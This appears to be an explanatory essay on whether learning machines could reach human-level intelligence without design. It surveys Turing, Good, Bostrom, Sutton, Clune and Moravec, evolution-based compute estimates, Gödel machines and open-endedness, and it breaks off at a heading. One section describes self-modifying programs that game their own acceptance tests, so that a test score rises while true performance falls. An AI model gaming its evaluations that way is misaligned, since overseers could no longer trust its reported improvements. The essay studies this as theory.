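# Could machines that learn and improve on their own reach human-level intelligence without being designed to?

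## What the claim says and where it came from

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task through examples or practice, without a programmer writing out how to do it. This approach has produced programs that recognise speech, beat the best human players at chess and Go, and write passable prose. Some researchers suggest that, with enough computing power, a machine could reach human-level intelligence by learning and improving itself, without anyone having to work out how intelligence works or build it piece by piece.

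The claim combines two questions, how capable the machine becomes and how much of it people designed. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other, because people might design much of a machine that reaches human level, and a machine that nobody designed might never get past the level of an insect.

### Learning from a score

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's route around a flat depends on a few hundred adjustable numbers. It cleans, weighs the dust in its bin, changes some of the numbers at random and cleans again the next day. If it collects more dust, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old numbers. After a few months it will probably go under the sofa, even though nobody has told it to.

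Reinforcement learning is a more refined version of this trial and error. The machine receives a numerical reward as it goes along (say, a point for each gram of dust and minus five for hitting a chair leg), and a learning rule makes the moves that led to reward more likely. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes the reward as one "that the person training the model establishes".

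An evolutionary algorithm works on many candidates at once. For example, it might start with a hundred vacuum cleaners that have different numerical settings. At the end of the day, a formula called the fitness function scores each one. The algorithm copies the best ten with small random changes, discards the rest and starts the next generation.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word in very large amounts of mostly human-written text. During this stage, called pretraining, a learning rule repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to make its next guess a little better. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards, when the model has already absorbed a good part of what people have written down.

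A system improves itself when it helps to make a lasting change to itself that raises its performance. The vacuum cleaner does this, but it learns the same way in month six as on the first day, and it has nothing left to learn once the floor is clean. Recursive self-improvement and open-ended learning are stronger ideas. In recursive self-improvement, the changes also make the system better at producing further improvements. For example, the cleaner could rewrite its own learning rule and then learn the next flat in half the time. Open-ended learning keeps producing new and learnable skills or tasks instead of ending when one fixed goal is met.

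To distinguish recursive self-improvement from the ordinary kind, one has to compare an earlier and a later version of the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, by running both from the same starting point with equal budgets. A rising score isn't enough, because a system whose way of learning never changes can also have a rising score.

### What people supply beforehand

The vacuum cleaner found the dust under the sofa by itself. Before it did, people had fixed six things:

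- its body and sensors: wheels, brush, bumper, a scale under the bin
- its learning rule: change a few numbers at random and try again
- its starting knowledge: perhaps a floor plan from the factory
- its tasks or surroundings: this flat, with this furniture
- its scoring rule: grams of dust
- its rule for keeping changes: keep the new numbers if the bin is heavier

People supply these six parts, and every learning machine has some version of them, so "without being designed to" is a matter of degree. For any system, one can ask which of the six parts people fixed and how much of the eventual skill was already in them. A language model, for example, starts with an enormous amount of knowledge. If such a model reached human-level intelligence, that would largely settle whether learning machines can reach it, but would leave open whether they can do so without being designed to.

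### The claim in four parts

Put in a form that evidence could count for or against, the claim contains four assertions:

1. Computing power is the main obstacle to human-level machine intelligence.
2. Learning can replace knowledge that people write in by hand.
3. Learning can also replace the hand-made learning rule, tasks and goals.
4. The process continues to human level without stalling.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Plenty of evidence supports the claim about replacing hand-written knowledge, but that evidence does not establish the others.

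The worry about stalling is old. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but did not claim that the comparison proved anything about machines. The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement. If all improvements are the same size and each leads on average to half of another, a first improvement yields 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 improvements in total, and then the process stops. The total grows without limit only if each improvement leads on average to at least one more.

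In this claim, a "human-level" machine is a single system that can do the range of intellectual work a competent adult can do, and can learn, about as well as that adult would, new kinds of work that nobody prepared it for. Superhuman skill in one field, which machines have long had in chess, isn't enough. The machine doesn't have to be conscious or work like a brain.

### Who asserted what

Turing, who comes first, gave computing power very little weight. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He would have been surprised if that took more than a billion binary digits of storage, about half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and he thought existing machines were probably fast enough. The problem was "mainly one of programming". At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might finish in fifty years, or three thousand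 person-years, if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". His proposal already contained the idea that learning can replace hand-written knowledge, but it still relied on a designer. An experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then build another. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change to fix it.

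Turing also saw a limit on learning only from rewards and punishments, because the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. Learning a billion digits of program this way would take roughly a billion rewards and punishments, so he wanted the teacher to have a language as well. He had experimented with one child machine and taught it a few things, but he called his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

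The statistician Irving John Good supplied the idea of machines that build better machines. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument starts from a machine already beyond human level, so it doesn't show whether learning alone could produce one, though people often cite it in support of undesigned intelligence. Good held that designing the first ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both.

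The philosopher Nick Bostrom made computing power central to the argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that earlier AI research couldn't have succeeded because the hardware was too weak. Computers in the 1970s had roughly the power of an insect's brain, and they achieved roughly an insect's intelligence. He estimated that human-level intelligence would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, taking the lower figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec. With enough hardware and "the right sort of programming", he argued, machines could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects.

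Bostrom proposed to copy the learning rules and the initial wiring from the brain, and guessed that neuroscience would know enough to do this by about 2012. He expected the copying to be modest. His evidence included an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and that region became sensitive to visual features. If one patch of cortex can learn another's job, neither can have much specific knowledge built in by evolution. The experiment is good evidence that learning can replace built-in knowledge, but it is no evidence that learning can work without a ready-made learning rule, because the cortex already had one.

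Bostrom thought that backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors, worked for a few thousand artificial neurons but scaled badly beyond that. Engineers now use it to train language models with many billions of adjustable numbers. The obstacle was largely a shortage of computing power and data, though it had looked like a missing learning rule. Bostrom was more cautious about timing than his title suggests, and in a 2008 postscript he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than an even chance.

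In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) turned the point about computing into a general rule about the field. He argued that when researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, it helps at first, but then progress levels off and a simpler method that uses much more computation overtakes the program. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

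The record is strong, but it shows something narrower than readers sometimes take from it. In all four cases, people had decided in advance what counted as success, such as checkmate or the right word. Sutton himself notes that learning played no large part in the 1997 chess program, so that program succeeded mainly through search. He also still sees a role for designers, who he thinks should build in "only the meta-methods" that can find the contents of minds, rather than the contents themselves.

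Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) proposed learning the meta-methods themselves. An AI-generating algorithm would learn three things that researchers normally make by hand: the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, and the training environments, including the reward that defines success in each. Clune argued partly from the same history as Sutton, and partly from the fact that Darwinian evolution, "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", produced the human mind. Evolution does show that human-level intelligence can arise without a designer. But it used what Clune called unfathomable amounts of computation, so it doesn't show that anyone could repeat the process in practice.

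The environments are the hard part. A program that only plays Go against itself will never learn to drive or write poetry, because Go requires neither. Rewarding environments for producing intelligence would require a measure of intelligence that works from the very beginning. Clune borrowed the example of giving IQ tests to bacteria and breeding from the best scorers. Every bacterium would score zero, so the search would have no way to tell which to breed from. He tentatively suggested rewarding an environment if agents can make progress in it and if those trained in earlier environments learn it faster than beginners do, but he said he did not have the answer. He also granted that people would still supply some building blocks, such as the kinds of artificial neuron, and that nobody knew how much computing the process would take. He thought, with "high uncertainty", that his approach was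 more likely than the hand-built one to reach general AI first, meaning AI about as smart as people or smarter.

By 2025 the supposed bottleneck had moved again. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argued that language models are running out of human text that could still improve them, and that imitating people will not take a machine beyond people in many important fields. Their remedy is data that the machine generates by acting in the world. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. Automating rewards on this scale is one answer to Turing's worry about the poverty of rewards. But people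 built the proof checker, and most of life has no scoring rule as good.

For everything else, Silver and Sutton would take rewards from measurable consequences, such as a user's heart rate or marks in a Spanish exam. The user would choose the goal and correct the reward over time. People would still have to write the exam, and Silver and Sutton deliberately keep people involved in the scoring so that the system remains steerable. They acknowledge that their own tradition stalled when programs that had mastered board games and video games by reinforcement learning did not move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They think today's methods can make that move, and they expect abilities beyond any human's in many fields.

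| | Computing power is the main obstacle | Learning replaces hand-written knowledge | Learning replaces its own rule, tasks and goals | It continues to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | No, programming is | Yes, as a hope | No, an experimenter selects | Hopes so, with a teacher |
| Good | No, understanding is | Not part of the argument | No | Argues only from beyond that level |
| Bostrom | Yes, for past failures | Yes | No, copy them from the brain | Yes, and soon beyond |
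| Sutton | Yes, in the long run | Yes | No, people build the methods | Does not say |
| Clune | Partly, amount unknown | Yes | Yes, mostly | Thinks it likely |
| Silver and Sutton | No, new data are | Yes | Rewards in part | Yes, and beyond |

Nobody in the table asserts all four without reservation. Clune comes closest, and his is a research proposal with its central component missing.

### The companies

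Three of these authors have since co-founded companies based on such ideas, which gives them a stake in the answer. Kahn reported that Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. GV, an investor in Recursive Superintelligence, lists Clune as one of the company's co-founders on its page *Recursive Superintelligence*.

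The startup Recursive Superintelligence has the aim closest to the full claim. It emerged from stealth in May 2026 with $650 million. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* quotes its announcement that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The company plans to automate AI research first and other sciences later.

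Its chief executive, Richard Socher, holds that one AI improving another is merely improvement, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*. He calls it recursive only if the whole process of having an idea, carrying it out and checking the result runs automatically. A system can meet that standard without being recursive as defined above, because it could run with no people in it and still be no better at finding its hundredth improvement than its first. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) counted more than $3 billion of investment in recursive self-improvement over the six months to October 2026, and reported that no company had yet got the full loop to run.

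## How much computing an undesigned route would need

If computing power is the main obstacle to human-level intelligence, it should be possible to estimate how much is enough. The best-known estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose figure Bostrom used as his lower bound.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot-vision programs do a similar job, so it offers a rough exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing. He reasoned in three steps:

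1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

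The third step is the least certain, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina. Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when it played, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, so the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. Moravec called that fraction plausible, but he had no measurement of it, and a fraction ten times smaller would have sounded plausible too.

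In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes the comments of Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg got a higher figure by counting signals in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He assumed about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Under Moravec's method, this correction lowers Moravec's estimate to between 10^6 and 10^7 MIPS, although Sandberg thought it raised the estimate. Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones. These methods leave the answer uncertain by a factor of about ten thousand.

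Moravec expected computers with 10^8 MIPS to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He was nearly right about speed. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip can on paper perform about 2 × 10^15 simple (8-bit) operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. That is twenty times Moravec's figure for a brain. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100. At that price, the computing power Moravec estimated for one brain costs $2,500. The comparison is rough because an 8-bit operation does less than a general instruction, but even Sandberg's higher figure would need only five H100s.

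### Running a brain and finding one

Moravec's number is the computing speed needed to run a finished mind, and it doesn't include the work of developing one. Moravec knew that robots would need training. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer in a robot, learning from large sets of examples "under careful human supervision" before engineers copied the results into each machine. But he didn't work out how much computing the training would need.

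Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks Moravec went wrong here. According to the wiki article *Bio Anchors*, he thinks the right comparison for training is somewhere between a human childhood and the whole of evolution.

Twenty years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, so at Moravec's estimate of its speed, a brain performs about 6 × 10^22 operations while growing up. AI companies now routinely use far more than that to train a single model. But a child is born with a learning rule, a body and a good deal of wiring. A machine meant to develop without design can't be given those at the start, so the estimate must also include the computing needed to search for them.

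### Computing or knowledge

Moravec argued mainly from history that the pace of AI progress depended on computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. Programs that learn also became more common. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but above 100 MIPS, newer programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

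Hanson, an economist, suspected that the cases were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought a lack of computing held those fields back, and had instead chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Progress in chess, vision and speech could therefore follow the hardware closely without being evidence about these other problems.

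Moravec answered that human intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of those terabytes. Moravec conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He still thought computing was the limit in 1998.

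One of Moravec's own examples supports Hanson. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. Nobody had to write down how each word sounds, but people still supplied that knowledge by speaking. Moravec was right that computing power lets a machine absorb such knowledge, but it doesn't create the recordings. Language models depend on human text in the same way.

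Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, objected that an intelligent machine needs the right structure as well as speed. He gave Go as a harder case than chess. Programs that use learning and search have since beaten the best human Go players, which weakens his example, although people chose the structure of those programs.

### Whose trial and error?

Moravec thought the search for the right program was feasible. He wrote that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 "survival experiments", including the failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress. He didn't explain the figure, but it can't include every animal with a brain, since about 10^19 insects are alive today.

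He also built a toy model of how fast the search might go. In the model, a baseline computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, its power doubles each year, and human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS. That millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so a thousand researchers with one baseline machine each succeed in about year 20. If their employer fires half of them and spends the savings on doubling everyone else's computing, the date moves to year 19. With 125 researchers and eight times the computing each, it moves to year 17. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough power in year 14.

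Moravec didn't believe the last of these. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in the time, because many discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model leaves out the number of trials needed, the resources each would take, and how the rate of successful trials depends on researchers and machines. Without these, the date follows entirely from the assumption that AI arrives when a computer reaches 10^8 MIPS. Hanson added that if adding researchers never became inefficient, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware was cheap enough.

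In Moravec's model, engineers do the searching. They try things, keep what works and "cheat" by looking at how biology solved the problem. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec kept the figure of 10^14 instructions a second but expected robots with human intellect only by about 2040, after generations comparable to lizards, mice and monkeys. The mouse-like robots would learn from rewards and penalties defined by programmers, and the monkey-like ones would rehearse in simulations that took thousands of programmers to build. Moravec was forecasting what a large engineering industry would build, which is a much weaker claim than that a machine could reach human-level intelligence if people left it to itself.

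### The cost of running evolution again

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) tries to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat evolution inside a computer, without engineers designing the intelligence. It counts neurons rather than animals, because an evolutionary algorithm has to run each candidate's brain to score it.

The estimate starts with 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons at once. The computing needed for each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A crude model that treats groups of neurons as units needs about one operation a second per neuron. The simplest model of a single neuron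 needs about 1,000, and a very detailed one about 10^10.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. Based on their own inputs, the lower end seems to be 10^34, a thousand times higher than they wrote. Over a year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the corrected range comes to a total of about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations.

Ajeya Cotra reached a similar number in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which the blog Cold Takes explains as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, as Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) describe in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The comparison that needs the most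 computing, the "evolution anchor", has a median of about 10^41 operations. She expected better algorithms to halve this every two years, down to about 10^36 by 2100.

Today's training runs use a tiny fraction of the computing in these totals. The largest that Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI probably used more for GPT-6 Astra. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported that the company trained it on more than 100,000 chips, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that training took 90 to 120 days. If each chip ran at an H100's rated speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second for 120 days, or about 10^7 seconds, the total would be 10^5 × 2 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^27 operations. Newer chips are faster than an H100, but no run keeps its chips fully busy, so the true total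 could be several times higher or lower.

| | Total operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty years of one brain, at Moravec's speed | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times less |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, rough estimate | 2 × 10^27 | 4 times more |
| Cotra's evolution anchor, her projection for 2100 | 10^36 | 2 × 10^9 times more |
| Cotra's evolution anchor, 2020 median | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 times more |
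| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected low end | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 times more |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 times more |

Doing 10^41 operations in a year would take about 1.6 × 10^18 H100s running at full speed, or more than two trillion copies of the largest known data centre. The computing used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would go from Grok 4's level to 10^41 operations in about 20 years. But companies achieved that growth partly by buying many more chips, and Infobae already puts the operating cost of Astra's training at $500 million to $1 billion. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, reaching 10^41 operations would take 36 years. Nobody knows whether either trend can last that long.

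### Whether evolution was lucky

All these totals assume that one run of evolution would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, anyone asking the question would live on one of those planets. They would look back on a history in which evolution produced intelligence, just as they would if intelligence arose easily. If intelligence is that rare, a programmer might have to simulate vast numbers of planets before it evolved on one of them.

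Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours theories on which many observers exist. The easy universe has 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as the hard one, so the assumption favours it by that factor, which outweighs almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. All observers come from planets where evolution produced intelligence, so the fact that it did so on Earth is not evidence of how likely it was.

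Someone who prefers the second rule has to look for evidence that this selection doesn't distort, such as intelligence that evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are also very clever. The steps from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be extremely improbable. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which happened only once, or the final steps to human ability. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never lead to anything like a human's.

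The timing of intelligence on Earth suggests how many "hard steps" its evolution needed, meaning steps so improbable that each would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence within a time t grows in proportion to t^n, so planets that succeed tend to do so late. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about 4.4 billion of roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80%. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early, and with twenty steps about 1% would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and under the same model it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. However, the model gives no upper limit on how improbable each step was, and a single sufficiently improbable step would require more computing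 than the budget allows.

### Savings and hidden costs

Even if evolution wasn't lucky, it was inefficient, so its total computation may greatly overstate what a deliberate search would need. Evolution has no foresight, so it keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Much of its selection was for traits like resistance to parasites, and it often worked against large brains because they use energy and take time to mature. Generations are also slow, and an animal can't copy what it has learned into its offspring's brain, whereas engineers can quickly copy a trained program. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and saw no good way to choose between them. The gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's median is a factor of about 10^14. A reduction of 10^5 would leave a gap of about two billion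 times, while 10^25 would more than close it, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the route is feasible.

The totals also leave out some of the computing needed, because they cover brains but not bodies or the world around them. Evolution took place in the physical world, but a programmer has to compute every collision and gust of wind that matters. Real robots would avoid that computing, but they learn in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimated that repeating important evolutionary developments with them might take millions of years. They thought a much simpler artificial world would probably be enough, perhaps one with a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

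That suggestion would save a lot of computing, but someone has to design the surroundings and scoring rules, which are two of the six things that people supply to a learning machine. Some savings, such as faster generations, require no insight into intelligence. Many of the others replace computing with human design, so a budget that relies on them is not a budget for an undesigned route.

Language models save even more computing by starting from human text. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN reports that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, about 10^15 times less than the evolution anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's overall forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates fall between the late 2020s and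 the 2040s. The progress since her report makes human-level AI look closer, but it gives little reason to think that evolving intelligence from scratch needs only modest computing. The text came from people who already had human brains, and the computing used to train a model doesn't include what it would take to evolve those brains.

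## What mathematics says about self-improvement and endless novelty

A machine that got better at searching might need far less computing than evolution did. Computer scientists have proved several results about what such a machine could and couldn't do. The results are exact, and most of the disagreement is about whether their assumptions fit real machines.

### A machine that proves each change is worth making

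In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms, which are statements that people have written in and that the machine takes as true. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever people know about how the surroundings respond, and how rewards add up. The machine tries to maximise its utility u, the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

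u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + ... + r(T)]

The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that installing it beats not installing it. The proof has to end with this inequality:

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

If the searcher finds such a proof and there is still time before t, the machine switches to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher.

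This is stricter than accepting any improvement. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite it might find later. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns one point an hour. It has just found a rewrite that earns two points an hour, and in another ten hours it would find one that earns five. If the first rewrite deletes the searcher, switching yields 200 points and waiting yields 10 + 90 × 5 = 460, so the machine should wait. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, switching yields 10 × 2 + 90 × 5 = 470, so it should switch.

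Schmidhuber calls such a switch "globally optimal", meaning that, if the axioms are consistent, switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The comparison also covers every later change the new program would make, so the machine needs no separate proof that it is getting better at improving itself. But the new program needn't be the best possible, or even clever. Schmidhuber points out that if repeating one simple action forever is most rewarding, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

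### Why it has stayed on paper

Useful proofs are hard to find. Schmidhuber's first searcher tries small proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 30 instructions gets 1/10^30 of the time, so the search may take 10^30 times as long as running that program alone. An H100 chip would need about 16 million years to perform 10^30 operations. The machine could replace this searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the first proof.

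The benefit of some good rewrites can't be proved. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore a rewrite if it can't prove the benefit. Schmidhuber answers that humans couldn't do much in such a case either. That seems too pessimistic, since engineers routinely try changes without proof, measure the results and keep the changes that help.

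AI has recently become much better at finding proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But mathematicians already knew exactly what they wanted to prove. For a robot vacuum cleaner, somebody would first have to write axioms about dust, furniture and pets, and if those axioms were false, the robot could still make a bad change to its own code on the basis of a valid proof.

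Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept statistical evidence of improvement instead of a proof, because proofs are hard to obtain when a system learns from noisy observations. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) likewise says that a feasible Gödel machine has long been elusive and that later systems relaxed the demand for proof.

People must also supply the reward. The machine may change its own reward formula, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old formula. So although a Gödel machine can replace its hand-made learning rule, which most learning systems cannot do, it still pursues the goal people gave it.

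### Tests in place of proofs

A system can instead keep a change if it does well in tests, as the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) does. But Moser, Frolov and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no test can be perfect. They consider any "gate", a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. Suppose the current program outputs 0 and a better one would output 1. Someone can write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must therefore either accept a candidate that is no improvement or reject one that is. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the gate only has to be right two-thirds of the time on each candidate.

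The candidate is contrived, and a gate can still be useful despite this result. But a gate must either accept some bad changes or miss some good ones. A Gödel machine with true axioms, for example, never accepts a bad change but misses some good ones.

The guarantees hold again if the gate limits how long each candidate runs and how many candidates it considers, because it can then try them all. But they apply only to the score on that limited test. Moser and colleagues constructed a sequence of changes in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls, as it would for a pupil who each week memorised one more past exam question and forgot two things that weren't in the exam.

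Lu (2026) proved another limit in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*. A program that rewrites itself, including the part that makes the improvements, can never solve a problem that is uncomputable from the resources available to it. This limit still allows everything a computer could work out with unlimited time and memory, so a weak chess program and a world-beating one both fall within it. Lu notes that the theory sets no ceiling on practical improvement.

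### A definition of endless novelty

A machine could improve for years and then run out of things to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave a formal definition of a system that never runs out. The system produces a series of artifacts, which could be scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer studies them and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

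- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, there is always a less predictable artifact further ahead.
- **Learnability:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the better it predicts any particular later one.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading a research lab's papers. To put numbers on it, suppose each paper uses every idea from the earlier papers and adds one new idea. After the student has read t papers, her error on paper T is the number of ideas in it that she hasn't met, so ℓ(t, T) = T − t. When she has read ten papers, paper 20 contains ten unfamiliar ideas and paper 21 contains eleven, so the lab meets the novelty condition. When she has read fifteen, paper 20 contains five unfamiliar ideas, so the lab also meets the learnability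 condition.

Random noise fails because its novelty runs out. Someone who watches a fair coin soon learns that heads and tails are equally likely, and from then on the millionth toss is no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns may surprise the viewer with each channel, but it also fails, because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

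A finite game stops producing novelty once a player has mastered it. Suppose the artifacts are successive versions of a program learning noughts and crosses, and the observer predicts each version's results against a perfect player. Once the program plays perfectly, every game is a draw and the observer's error stays at zero. Go is far larger, but an observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

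### Does superhuman intelligence need it?

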